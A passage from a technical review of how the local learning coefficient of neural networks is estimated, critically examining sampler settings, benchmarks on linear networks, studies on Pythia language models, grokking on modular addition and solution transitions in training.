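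The exact λ does not change during this training, so the rise in the estimate only looks like a success. The components the network has not yet learned are tiny but nonzero, so the product of its matrices has rank 5 from the start. All 25 entries of the product can then vary independently, so λ is 25/2 = 12.5 at every checkpoint. The estimate probably rises because the sampler can't detect the smallest components at the scale it explores, especially in chains of only 100 steps.

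The estimate here reflects that the network is effectively using more components. It behaves like the effective exponent at one scale that Vaintrob describes. Ordering the checkpoints by the estimate tells us something about what the network has learned, but it does not order them by the coefficient in the free energy theorem.

### Which sampler works best

In *From Global to Local*, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland used these networks to benchmark samplers. They tested four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with 100 problems in each. For each estimate, they ran a single chain of 50,000 steps and discarded the first 45,000. They repeated the test over a range of step sizes.

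They compared five samplers. The first two were plain SGLD and SGLD with RMSProp, a preconditioner of the kind described earlier. The third, an Adam-like version of SGLD, also averages the gradients themselves. The other two, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat, give the weights momentum. The thermostat also adjusts the friction as the chain runs.

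All five samplers had an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. Large positive and negative errors can also average to near zero, so Hitchcock and Hoogland looked at the spread too. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions combined low average error with low spread over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. Their advantage was clear in models with at least a million parameters and less clear at 100,000. These results fit the earlier analysis of step size and curvature.

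Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to the Adam-like version because its failures are obvious, which is much safer when a network's true λ is unknown. Above a certain step size, RMSProp's estimates jump to orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of d/2, where d is the number of parameters, and the loss along the chain shows large spikes. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, and its loss curves look normal. They saw similar behaviour from RMSProp on a small language model, where plain SGLD was less consistent across step sizes.

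For each sampler in the benchmark, Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured the share of all pairs of networks that the estimates put in the same order as the true coefficients. The two adaptive samplers ranked the linear networks well even at step sizes too small for accurate estimates. When the steps are too small, the chains don't have time to spread out and the estimates are too low, but they can be too low by similar proportions, so their order can still be correct.

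This result is weaker than it sounds because the networks differed greatly in width, depth and rank. Their true coefficients would often have been far apart, and even a crude measure of size would order many pairs correctly. The safety arguments compare two solutions of the same network, and those solutions may have much closer coefficients.

### What convergence proofs require

Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution usually assume that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with M layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights. The assumption therefore holds only for M = 1, which is the only case without degenerate minima.

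A one-parameter example shows how the sampler can diverge. If the loss is u⁴ and we ignore the noise and the pull towards the checkpoint, each step multiplies u by 1 − 2ηnβu², where η is the step size and β is the inverse temperature. When ηnβ is 0.0001, each step brings u closer to zero as long as |u| is below 100. Beyond 100, each step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, so the chain diverges. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem that this basic kind of sampler diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

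In practice, a chain that starts at a good minimum may never get near the region where this happens. But nobody has proved how far a chain will move in 50,000 steps or how well it samples the neighbourhood it visits. The theorem behind the estimator also assumes a bounded region of weights, whereas the penalty on distance only discourages distant settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider what confines the chains to be an open problem.

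### When the diagnostics pass but the estimate is wrong

When the answer isn't known, researchers have to choose settings by looking at the chains. Shirodkar and Narayanan do this strictly, in a paper that mainly proposes measures of degeneracy that need less computation. They try 25 combinations of step size and γ, running four chains of 1,100 steps for each. To pass, a combination must have a Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, of at most 1.10. Each chain must also be equivalent to at least 25 independent draws. Among the combinations that pass, they choose the one with the lowest coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean. They then check the result against a run about nine times longer.

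They applied the estimator to 14 combinations of hidden width and rank, all with ten inputs and five outputs, whose exact coefficients range from 9 to 25. The estimates averaged 99% of the exact values and ranged from 61% to 103%. But these estimates used γ = 5, which came from a calibration that targets the known λ. Their ordinary procedure, which does not use the known λ, had given γ = 300 for the same family of networks.

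The ordinary procedure can fail badly on a second family of models, networks that multiply three matrices and have 20 inputs, 20 outputs and two hidden layers of equal width. Shirodkar and Narayanan used target ranks of 16 to 19, for which Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 200 at every hidden width of 24 or more. They calibrated the sampler in three ways, and at a hidden width of 128 the estimates were about 6.7, 0.50 and 0.081. The lowest estimate came from the least restricted search over settings, which mostly chose values of γ between 300 and 1,000.

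The paper gives two explanations for the discrepancy, and the more convincing one concerns how the settings are chosen. A strong pull towards the checkpoint keeps the chains close together, so they agree quickly and vary little. A rule that favours low variation therefore tends to select settings that hide most of the directions the estimate should count. The paper also attributes part of the discrepancy to the difference between the local and global coefficients, but this can't be right because the local λ at any exact solution must be at least the global value of 200.

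The settings chosen for these linear networks had a coefficient of variation of 0.014, so repeated estimates differed by only 1 or 2%. An estimate can therefore be repeatable to within a few per cent and still be too low by a factor of 30 or more. The Gelman–Rubin statistic and the longer run cannot detect this error either, because they test only whether the sampler has settled at the chosen γ, not whether γ is suitable.

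A high rank correlation between the estimates and the exact coefficients across networks of different sizes is only a minimum requirement for the estimator. For the 14 combinations with two matrices, Shirodkar and Narayanan report a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. For the estimates that came within 1% of the truth on average, the correlation was only 0.717. They attribute the lower figure to nearly tied coefficients, though an estimate at 61% of its true value is a large error regardless of ties. They also point out that multiplying the hidden width by the rank, without using the weights, gives a correlation of 0.99.

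The repeatability of an estimate also depends on whether the sampling or the training is repeated. Shirodkar and Narayanan trained small transformers on modular addition and estimated λ for several training runs that differed only in random seed. Making the sampling chains about nine times longer reduced the sampler's own variation by a third, but the standard deviation across training runs fell only from 80 to 76. Most of the variation came from differences between the trained networks, which rerunning the sampler on a single checkpoint would not have revealed.

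### Nonlinear networks

Few exact values are known for networks with nonlinear units. Furman and Lau noted in 2024 that nobody had calculated λ for any deep nonlinear network. Kurumadani's upper bounds from March 2026, for networks with one hidden layer, can show that an estimate is too high but not that it is too low. Most of the failures described above are underestimates, so the lower bound from the curvature, half the rank of the Hessian, is a more useful check for them. The early estimates for a five-unit ReLU network fell below this bound.

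*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives a formula for the local learning coefficient, λ, of networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Scaling up a hidden unit's incoming weights can be cancelled by scaling down its outgoing ones, so each unit contributes one fewer independent direction than it has weights. For addition modulo p, a network with K hidden units has λ = K(3p − 1)/2 if the solution is generic and the network is not too wide. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is 80,896, slightly below the 81,408 of a regular model with the same number of weights.

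The paper's experiments test only whether the final estimate grows in proportion to p and K, and it does. They could hardly test the estimate's absolute size, because training used about 1,124 examples with 53 outputs each, or roughly 59,600 numbers to fit. At an exact fit, the training loss can curve in at most that many directions, whereas the formula counts 161,792. The estimator is sensitive to the sampler settings, so the paper keeps them fixed and interprets the estimates only up to an unknown scale.

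The paper's formula for the early, memorising solution can't be compared directly with its formula for the later, generalising solution. The memorising formula treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only the outgoing ones. Freezing weights removes directions from the count, so the two formulas give values for different models. For the same network, the memorising formula gives a λ between 2,783 and 27,136. If the values were comparable, the memorising solution would be the simpler one, contrary to the paper's interpretation of its estimates.

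Success on linear networks might not carry over to other networks. Linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy, such as ReLU units that never switch on for the data at hand. Hitchcock and Hoogland list this lack of variety as a key limitation of their benchmark. The test networks also had matrices with exactly reduced rank, so some components were zero. This is close to the case in which Vaintrob expects the free energy formula to work, but he argues that real weight matrices have no such clean separation.

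The tests also used different settings. Those on large linear networks used a million examples and β = 1/log n, so nβ ≈ 72,400, with γ = 1. By the formula for a quadratic loss, γ halves a direction's contribution to the estimate at a curvature of about 0.000014. For the network that squares its inputs, which had nβ = 30 and γ = 5, this happens at a curvature of about 0.17, some 12,000 times higher. The accuracy that Furman and Lau found is therefore weak evidence for the accuracy of estimates made with settings like those of the second network. Rerunning the linear benchmark at nβ = 30 would measure the effect directly, since Aoyagi's formula already gives the correct answers.

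## Estimates on language models with billions of parameters

Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient (LLC, λ) of a large language model, so researchers can't check estimates at this scale against an exact formula, as they can for linear networks. They can only compare the estimate with another property that should depend on λ. If the two rise and fall together, the estimate probably contains more than sampling noise. But they could also do so if every estimate were a thousand times too low, or if both depended on something else, such as how long the model has trained.

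### Compression as an indirect check

Urdshals and colleagues chose compressibility as the other property. Their description-length theorem links a lower λ to a shorter description of the trained model, so a checkpoint with a lower λ should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights. They tested this on Pythia, a suite of openly released language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The models they used had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order.

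Quantization means rounding the weights to a small set of values. The researchers first clipped every weight to the range from −m to m, then rounded it to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. The grid has n_q − 1 points, where n_q is an adjustable setting. With n_q = 8, for example, the seven points are 0, ±m/3, ±2m/3 and ±m. For each n_q, they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss.

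They then found the critical n_q, the smallest value that raises the loss by no more than 0.5 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A rise of 0.5 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 39%. They chose this threshold because the loss curves bend sharply near it. A higher critical n_q means the model is harder to compress.

Within each model, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates generally had a higher critical n_q. Linear fits to this relation had an R² of about 0.98 or more over the range fitted. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

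However, the fits leave out part of the data. Pythia's training runs last 143,000 steps, but Urdshals and colleagues used only checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000, because the original runs seemed unstable after that. They also dropped step 90,000 for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters, where their quantization algorithm failed. They fitted each line to a range of the remaining checkpoints and showed the others as faded points, without stating a rule for choosing the range. Leaving out points in this way makes a high R² easier to obtain.

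A bigger problem is that the LLC estimate and the critical n_q both rise during training. The researchers note that plotting the critical n_q against the training step gives much the same curves, so any quantity that rose smoothly during training could have produced a good fit. A stricter test would check whether the LLC estimate and the critical n_q change together from one checkpoint to the next, or whether they still agree across models with equal amounts of training.

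The results for other kinds of damage to the weights were weaker.

| Change to the weights | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantization with the best m | Nearly linear over part of training |
| Quantization with m set to the largest weight | Critical n_q rises with the estimate, but the linear fits are worse |
| Factorization, which drops the weakest components of some weight matrices | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerate less, but the curve flattens late in training for the largest model |
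| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerate less |
| Random noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation |
| Removal of random attention heads, then 1,000 steps of retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

### The formula and the fit

To connect λ with rounding, Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument that leads to

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

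where d is the number of parameters, ε is the tolerated rise in loss, and the number of bits per weight is log₂ n_q. They cite this formula as the reason to expect a straight line. But the formula makes the logarithm of n_q proportional to λ, and they fitted n_q itself. It is hard to tell the two apart over a narrow range. If n_q only doubles, a straight line fits an exponential curve with an R² of about 0.99.

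The formula's bits per weight also don't match the rounding scheme's. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight, which is at most 1/2 because λ can't exceed d/2. The rounding scheme uses at least 2 bits per weight, because its smallest workable grid has n_q = 4. Doubling n_q adds one bit per weight, which by the formula would require λ to rise by d, twice its maximum value. The estimates of λ were in the hundreds, and an estimate of 300 for the largest model gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight. The formula leaves out constants that matter at such a large tolerance, so this experiment can neither confirm nor refute it.

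One step in the derivation also looks weak. Rounding is safe if the whole grid cell around the checkpoint lies inside the low-loss region, but the argument only requires the cell's volume to be no larger than the region's. Suppose the loss is u² and a second weight has no effect on it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region in a square of side 1 is a strip 0.02 wide. A square cell of equal area has sides of about 0.14, so rounding could shift u by 0.07 and raise the loss to 50 times the tolerance. To keep the loss within the tolerance, a uniform grid needs a spacing of 0.02 for both weights. The compression method does not use a coarser grid in the flat directions, so degeneracy does not save it any bits.

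Curvature could produce the correlation without any change in λ. Rounding to a grid with spacing s shifts each weight by a roughly random amount with variance s²/12. If the loss is quadratic, the rounding raises the loss by about s²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. When the pull towards the checkpoint is strong, the LLC estimate is also proportional to that sum. If every curvature became four times as large, λ would stay the same, but the estimate would rise fourfold and the grid would have to be twice as fine to keep the loss increase the same.

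### What the estimates imply about the samples

Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD with an inverse temperature setting of nβ = 30 and a localization strength of γ = 300. They sampled blocks of 2,048 tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Each estimate used four chains, with 200 steps for models below a billion parameters and 100 steps for larger ones. At these settings, the formula for a quadratic loss implies that a direction must have a curvature of 10 to contribute half its true value to the estimate. This is about 700,000 times the corresponding curvature in the tests on large linear networks.

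An estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so it also measures how much the sampling damaged the model. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the loss rose by 3.3 nats on average, and an estimate of 300 means it rose by 10. A model that gave equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. Estimates in the hundreds therefore imply that the sampled networks had lost much or nearly all of their ability to predict text. By comparison, the quantization test stops at a rise of 0.5, which would correspond to an estimate of 15.

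This also explains why the estimates are so small. The researchers list several serious problems with current practice, one of which is that estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. But at nβ = 30, an estimate of one million would require the average loss to rise by more than 33,000 nats per token, so realistic values were never possible at this setting.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on β and report that the only theoretically justified value was too unstable to use. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, with the same settings, hypothesizing that the bias does not distort these comparisons. Comparisons between models of different sizes would be much less reliable, because the step size ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest. With plain SGLD, the weights in flat directions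 would reach almost their full variance in the smallest model, but only about 9% of it in the largest.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studies one model, Pythia-1B, at all 154 released checkpoints. It examines whether the parts of a network that carry out a task are also the parts whose weights the loss constrains most tightly.

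The task was to close nested brackets of four types, where the correct closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. The final model's top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the scored positions. In most of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which is usually also legal at those positions. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which are layers that process each position separately. By removing components and observing the effects, the researchers identified 26 components as the circuit for this task.

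The researchers also limit how far a sampler may move the weights. Inside their preserved region, the model's predictions diverge from the checkpoint's by at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. No weight matrix may move by more than half the typical size of its weights.

They then tested SGLD on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each, and ran two chains of 160 steps for each of the 24 conditions. They used γ = 100 and described the settings as standard for *DevInterp*, the software library for LLC estimation. For comparison, they ran chains with a far stronger pull towards the checkpoint.

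| Step size | nβ | γ | Median displacement, relative to typical weight size | Median divergence of predictions (nats) | Chains that ended in the preserved region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 636 | 100 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| 0.0001 | 636 | 100 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| 0.00001 | 1,700 | 100 | 2.96 | 2.24 | 0 of 48 |
| 0.0001 | 1,700 | 100 | 6.88 | 3.53 | 0 of 48 |
| 0.0000001 | 1.77 | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

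At the standard settings, the LLC estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. With the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172 at nβ = 636 and −544 at nβ = 1,700. Ji and colleagues explain that the random noise determined how far the weights moved, while the gradient trained the model on the bracket strings. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.379 to 0.81 with the smaller step size and nβ = 636.

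They calculate that keeping a chain's displacement to 5% of the typical weight size requires γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on where the chain goes, and the draws come from the localizing prior, a normal distribution around the checkpoint. The average loss over such draws still measures the sum of the curvatures, but not how many directions the loss constrains.

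The word "standard" is disputable here, because the introductory example in *DevInterp* uses nβ = 30 and a step size of 0.001. Those settings would not have kept the chains any closer to their starting point. With plain SGLD and nothing to pull the weights back, the example's 200 steps would move each weight in Pythia-1B by at least about 20 times its typical size.

Changing γ alone cannot solve this problem. At nβ = 636, the average rise in loss stays below 0.02 only if the estimate is below 13. If a model's true λ were one million, an accurate estimate within that limit would need an nβ of at least 50 million. The sampler would then need tiny steps and very precise gradients.

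### Does the estimate add anything to the Fisher information?

For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with a more controlled method. They changed one component at a time and defined the loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. The checkpoint is then an exact minimum, so the estimate can't be negative, and the curvature of the loss there equals the Fisher information. They drew random displacements from a normal distribution, kept those inside the preserved region, and gave more weight to draws with lower loss.

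With each weight displaced by about 2.5% of its typical size, the average loss matched the Fisher approximation to within 0.04% in the median case. The first correction to the approximation, which comes from terms of fourth order in the displacement, made up 0.032% of the estimate at the highest inverse temperature where it was measured. Inside the preserved region, the estimate was therefore almost entirely a count of directions with enough curvature, as in the formula for a quadratic loss.

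If some directions were clearly constrained and the rest perfectly free, this count would level off as the inverse temperature rises, and for a quadratic loss it would level off at λ. The researchers looked for a plateau by estimating the distribution of Fisher eigenvalues for every component at every checkpoint. The count never leveled off. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in inverse temperature, and six- to eightfold at still higher settings.

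The published figures imply a count of about 2,000 for a typical attention head, which has 2.1 million parameters, at the final checkpoint and the highest setting in the main analysis. Although this count covers only one head on one narrow task, it exceeds the estimates in the hundreds that Urdshals and colleagues obtained for entire models.

The missing plateau supports Vaintrob's objection that real networks have no sharp boundary between directions that matter and those that don't. It also makes comparisons between solutions less certain, because the count depends on where the cutoff lies. For example, if one solution has a count of 150 that triples with each tenfold increase in inverse temperature, and another has a count of 100 that quadruples, their order reverses after two increases, when the counts are 1,350 and 1,600.

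The result doesn't show that λ and the Fisher count are equal in the limit. At the highest inverse temperatures, Ji and colleagues calculated only the quadratic part of the estimate, because chains that sampled the actual loss failed their convergence checks there. Directions in which the loss grows like u⁴ have no Fisher information but each add 1/4 to λ, and their contribution would appear only at high inverse temperatures. The evidence is therefore strong only at the scales where they could sample the actual loss.

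Further from the checkpoint, the estimate does add something to the local measures. In separate runs that let the weights move by about 40% of their typical size, one MLP's estimate was 44% above its Fisher value at step 2,000. A large set of SGLD estimates at nβ = 1.77, whose chains also left the preserved region, correlated with the development of an internal feature, the model's record of the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after controls for loss, weight size and training step, and none of the local measures showed a similar relation. But it fell to 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so it mostly reflected a slow trend common to both.

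It is also unclear what these distant estimates measure. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the average loss along the chains was 10.6. Removing the loss gradient, which made the chain almost a pure random walk, raised the loss to 11.6. The estimate therefore depended mostly on how badly the network performs after large random changes to its weights.

Simpler Fisher measures were often more useful for identifying which components matter. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate and the sum of a component's Fisher eigenvalues ranked all 144 components almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The researchers also measured how sensitive the predictions are to scaling a component's output. Changes in this sensitivity between neighbouring checkpoints correlated at 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component. Changes in the count of constrained directions at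 high inverse temperature correlated with that effect's changes at 0.40 across all components and 0.09 within the circuit.

Ji and colleagues attribute the low figure to how a circuit component grows. Once it has formed, its effect strengthens along directions that the loss already constrains, which raises the sum of the curvatures but hardly changes the number of constrained directions. λ would also hardly change, because it does not depend on the size of a positive curvature. A mechanism could therefore become much more important to a model's behaviour with little change in its LLC.

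### Comparing the two studies

The two studies differ in almost every part of the measurement.

| | Urdshals and colleagues | Ji and colleagues, SGLD test | Ji and colleagues, preserved region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B |
| Weights that vary | All | One component, or all | One component |
| Data | The Pile | Bracket strings | Bracket strings |
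| Loss | Error on every next token | Error on closing brackets | Divergence from the checkpoint's predictions |
| Method | Preconditioned SGLD | Plain SGLD | Weighted random draws and Fisher eigenvalues |
| Chain length | 100 or 200 steps | 160 steps | No chain |
| nβ | 30 | 636 or 1,700 | 100 to 1,000,000 |

The negative estimates have little bearing on the quantization study. Pythia was trained to minimise error on general text, where an opening bracket is often a reasonable continuation. Its checkpoints are therefore far from a minimum of a loss that accepts only closing brackets, which makes negative estimates unsurprising. Urdshals and colleagues instead used the training data and loss, and their estimates rose smoothly during training for all but the smallest models.

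The displacement of the weights is a more serious problem for their results. With γ = 300, a chain that ran long enough would spread the weights in flat directions by about 0.058 each, which is two to four times the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B, judging by figures from Ji and colleagues. The quantization study does not report the actual distance, which preconditioning and short chains could change. However, estimates in the hundreds at nβ = 30 already imply a large loss of accuracy.

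The bracket study undermines the interpretation of the estimates as local learning coefficients, because λ describes the landscape close to the checkpoint and the samples came from much further away. It did not test their correlation with compressibility, which remains evidence that the estimates measure how easily changes to the weights damage a model. The estimates probably don't measure noise tolerance alone, since the tolerance for equal noise on every weight had no simple relation to the estimate. Preconditioning might explain the lack of a simple relation, however, because it gives different weights different amounts of noise.

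Two of the estimator's inventors, Edmund Lau and Daniel Murfet, also co-wrote the quantization study. It came out before the bracket study and concedes part of the criticism by listing a likely gap between estimated and true values as one of its main limitations. It also cites a proof that temperature acts like a resolution setting on the loss landscape, which is consistent with a count that keeps growing. On this view, an estimate can be useful for comparing checkpoints at one resolution even if it is far from λ. But the comparison would also have to hold at other resolutions to support a claim about which solution is simpler.

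The bracket study is a preprint about one model and one artificial task, which the model performs only moderately well. Its main results come from a single batch of 128 strings, although a second batch gave similar results for 33 of the components. The agreement between the LLC estimate and the effect of removing a component also depended on the data. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation was 0.64 on bracket strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, which had only 177 positions to score.

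The choice of units also affected the estimates, although it would not change the true λ. The researchers normally scaled displacements to the typical size of each group of weights. When they used equal displacements for all weights instead, the new ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.72 with the old one.

### Model size and cost

Pythia-6.9B is the largest model with an LLC estimate in either study. Ji and colleagues also mention a paper on susceptibilities that includes work on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Susceptibilities are related measures of how the sampled distribution responds to a change in the data. Neither study cites an estimate that a frontier developer has published for its own models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the quantization study.

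A single estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. The four chains processed about 26 million tokens in that time. In 32-bit precision, the current weights, the saved checkpoint, the gradient and the preconditioner's running averages would together take up about 110 GB, so a much larger model would have to be split across several GPUs.

If the compute per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same procedure on a model 100 times larger would take about 350 GPU-hours, which is a small amount for a large developer. But the procedure runs for only 100 steps, while the benchmark on linear networks used chains of 50,000. At that length, the estimate would take about 1,750 GPU-hours for Pythia-6.9B, or 73 days on one GPU, and about 175,000 GPU-hours for the larger model, not counting any search for suitable settings.

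## Whether the estimate separates solutions known to differ

The experiments on Pythia compared estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC, λ) with general properties of a model, such as how coarsely its weights can be rounded. A more direct test is to take two solutions that researchers can tell apart by other means and check whether their estimates differ in the expected direction. The result is most informative when both solutions share an architecture, a dataset and a training loss, because otherwise the loss alone might separate them. It is also more convincing if the researchers stated the expected direction before they saw the estimates.

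### Memorising and generalising on modular addition

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. A network trained on this task can memorise the answers to its training examples or find a rule that also works for new ones. Its accuracy on examples left out of training shows which it has done, so researchers can label the two solutions without λ.

A team at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023 trained small networks on this task for several primes p, and trained similar networks on random tables of answers, which contain no rule to learn. A table has p² entries, so the coefficient of a network that memorises it should grow in proportion to p². A network that has learned addition needs to fix only a number of parameters proportional to p, so its coefficient should grow at that rate. The test would have failed if both sets of estimates had grown at the same rate.

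The estimates, averaged over five runs, matched both predictions. They were about 8p for addition and, up to a constant offset, about 0.8p² for the random tables, where 0.8p² is the number of training examples. At p = 23, 8p is 184 and 0.8p² is about 423.

The growth rates are the strongest part of this result because they were predicted from theory. The estimate itself for addition was twice the predicted 4p, and the team explained the difference only afterwards, suggesting that its networks needed at least two copies of the addition circuit. The memorising networks trained poorly on larger tables, so the team trusted the quadratic fit only up to p = 25. As a result, only the networks with p between 23 and 25 can be compared directly.

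A bigger limitation is that the two kinds of network were trained on different data. Since λ depends on the data, the experiment is evidence that the estimator can distinguish an easy target from a hard one, but not that it can distinguish two solutions to the same problem. Memorising also need not be the more complex option. If we ignore the offset, the two fits cross at p = 10, and below that memorising would give the lower estimate.

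*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* compares checkpoints from the same training run, before and after the network generalises. Some networks fit their training examples early and start to generalise only much later, which is called grokking. The networks had 1,024 hidden units, which square their input, and were trained on 40% of the additions modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the held-out additions improved. The curves were similar for other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays.

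Both solutions fit the same data almost perfectly, so this experiment comes close to the equal-loss case in Hubinger's argument. The paper describes grokking as a move to a region with lower λ, so a level or rising estimate during generalisation would have counted against it. However, the direction was not a new prediction, because the hackathon team had already followed the estimate during training and found that it tracked the loss on held-out examples. That team got its best results after changing the temperature and restricting the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient, so it partly fitted the method to the outcome. The later paper's results from 100 seeds make the pattern much more secure.

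The rise before the peak is harder to explain, because the training accuracy had already stopped changing. In the free energy formula, a lower loss must offset a higher λ. With 1,124 training examples, a rise of 10 in λ requires the loss to fall by about 0.06 per example, which is impossible once the loss is close to zero. The early checkpoints may not have reached a minimum, in which case their estimates were too low and part of the rise came from the estimator.

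The paper also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The trace and the estimate both peaked before the networks generalised, then fell together. They diverged only after generalisation was complete, when the estimate kept falling and the trace began to rise. So the trace would have identified the change from memorising to generalising about as well as the estimate did, and it can be estimated without a sampler.

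The later separation shows that the estimate is not just a rescaled trace, but differences in curvature could still explain the separation. At the paper's settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the formula for a quadratic loss gives an estimate of about 188 for 1,000 directions with curvature 0.1 and about 86 for 200 directions with curvature 1. The estimate falls even though the trace doubles from 100 to 200. A count of the directions with substantial curvature would also fall.

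Shrinking weights could also lower the estimate when γ is fixed, even if λ stayed the same. Weight decay tends to shrink weights over time, and in a network that squares its inputs, smaller weights make the output less sensitive to small changes. The paper cites earlier work relating grokking to the norm of the weights, but its main comparison plots the estimate against loss, accuracy and the trace, not the norm.

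The two projects also got different results for the effect of width. The hackathon team found only slightly higher estimates in larger networks, whereas the grokking paper found that the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units. If λ measured only how complicated the rule for addition is, extra units should hardly change it. The grokking paper infers that a wide network's solution is not just a small network's solution plus unused units. The projects used different architectures and sampler settings, so it is unclear which result would hold more generally.

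### Solutions that follow one another in training

Carroll and colleagues chose a task with two solutions whose formulas are known. The task is in-context linear regression, in which a transformer reads input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule and predicts the next output. The general solution infers any linear rule from the pairs, while the specialised solution covers only the limited set of rules used in training. Their predictions differ when the rule is new, so researchers can compare the transformer's outputs with each formula.

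These transformers approached the general solution first and later moved to the specialised one, and the estimate rose. In grokking, by contrast, the network ends with the solution that generalises, and the estimate falls. The free energy formula is compatible with both. The specialised solution has a lower training loss, which can outweigh a higher λ, whereas the two solutions in grokking have nearly the same training loss. The explanation would have failed if the specialised solution had had the lower estimate as well as the lower loss. The formula would then have favoured it from the start and could not have explained why the general solution came first.

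The two solutions have different training losses, so they can be told apart without estimating λ. The estimate for the general solution may also be too low, because a transformer that later leaves that solution was probably not at a minimum there, and the estimator is biased downwards at checkpoints that are not at a minimum.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues used the estimate to help define the solutions they compared in small language models. They looked for stages in the curve of the estimate and examined which abilities and internal circuits emerged in each. Lau and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration that the estimate can detect the formation of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text when predicting later text. This is a reasonable way to look for changes that a smooth loss curve might hide. However,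 it is a weaker test of the estimator than defining the stages from behaviour first, because a change in ability that did not affect the estimate would be easy to overlook.

In their reinforcement learning experiment, Elliott and colleagues identified the solutions from the network's behaviour, without using the estimate. The network steers a mouse to a piece of cheese. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly and compare the network's action probabilities in every one with three reference policies: moving up or left at random, heading for the corner, and going straight to the cheese. They counted a checkpoint as following a policy if its distance from that policy was below 15% of the maximum possible.

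They predicted from their theory that regret would fall in sudden steps during training and that the estimate would rise at each step. The average estimate rose from 28 to 126 to 329, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85 across the 25 runs. If the estimates were independent and normally distributed, an estimate from one policy would exceed an estimate from the next policy only about 2% of the time. The prediction could have failed, but Chen and colleagues had already found similar rises in a small network, which made success more likely.

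Elliott and colleagues chose the training conditions that produced the largest share of runs with both transitions. This choice doesn't obviously bias the comparison of estimates, but the 25 runs make the two-transition sequence look more common than it is. When the cheese appeared in the corner less often and later rewards were discounted less, training skipped the middle policy.

As with in-context regression, a simpler measure would be enough, because regret already separates all three policies. The size of the estimates also raises doubts about how local they are. At the experiment's setting of nβ = 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that the sampled networks had an expected reward about 0.33 lower than the checkpoint, which is a large loss when the best achievable expected reward is about 0.86. If the checkpoints with the middle policy were 0.2 in regret above a nearby minimum, that would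 account for the whole difference between the estimates of 126 and 329.

In every run, the estimate also fell gradually during the third stage, although the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a move towards simpler representations of the same policy. If they are right, the same behaviour can have different values of λ, so a comparison between two behaviours depends partly on when in training researchers take the checkpoints.

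They also point out that a designer who wanted the mouse to seek the cheese might call the middle policy misaligned. That policy has a lower estimate than the intended one, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues would expect of a crude shortcut. In modular addition, however, the unwanted memorising solution had the higher estimate.

### Optimiser settings on an image classifier

Lau and colleagues tested whether training settings that usually improve generalisation also lower λ. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the learning rate, batch size or momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and held everything else constant. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of about zero. In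 further experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights was also associated with lower estimates.

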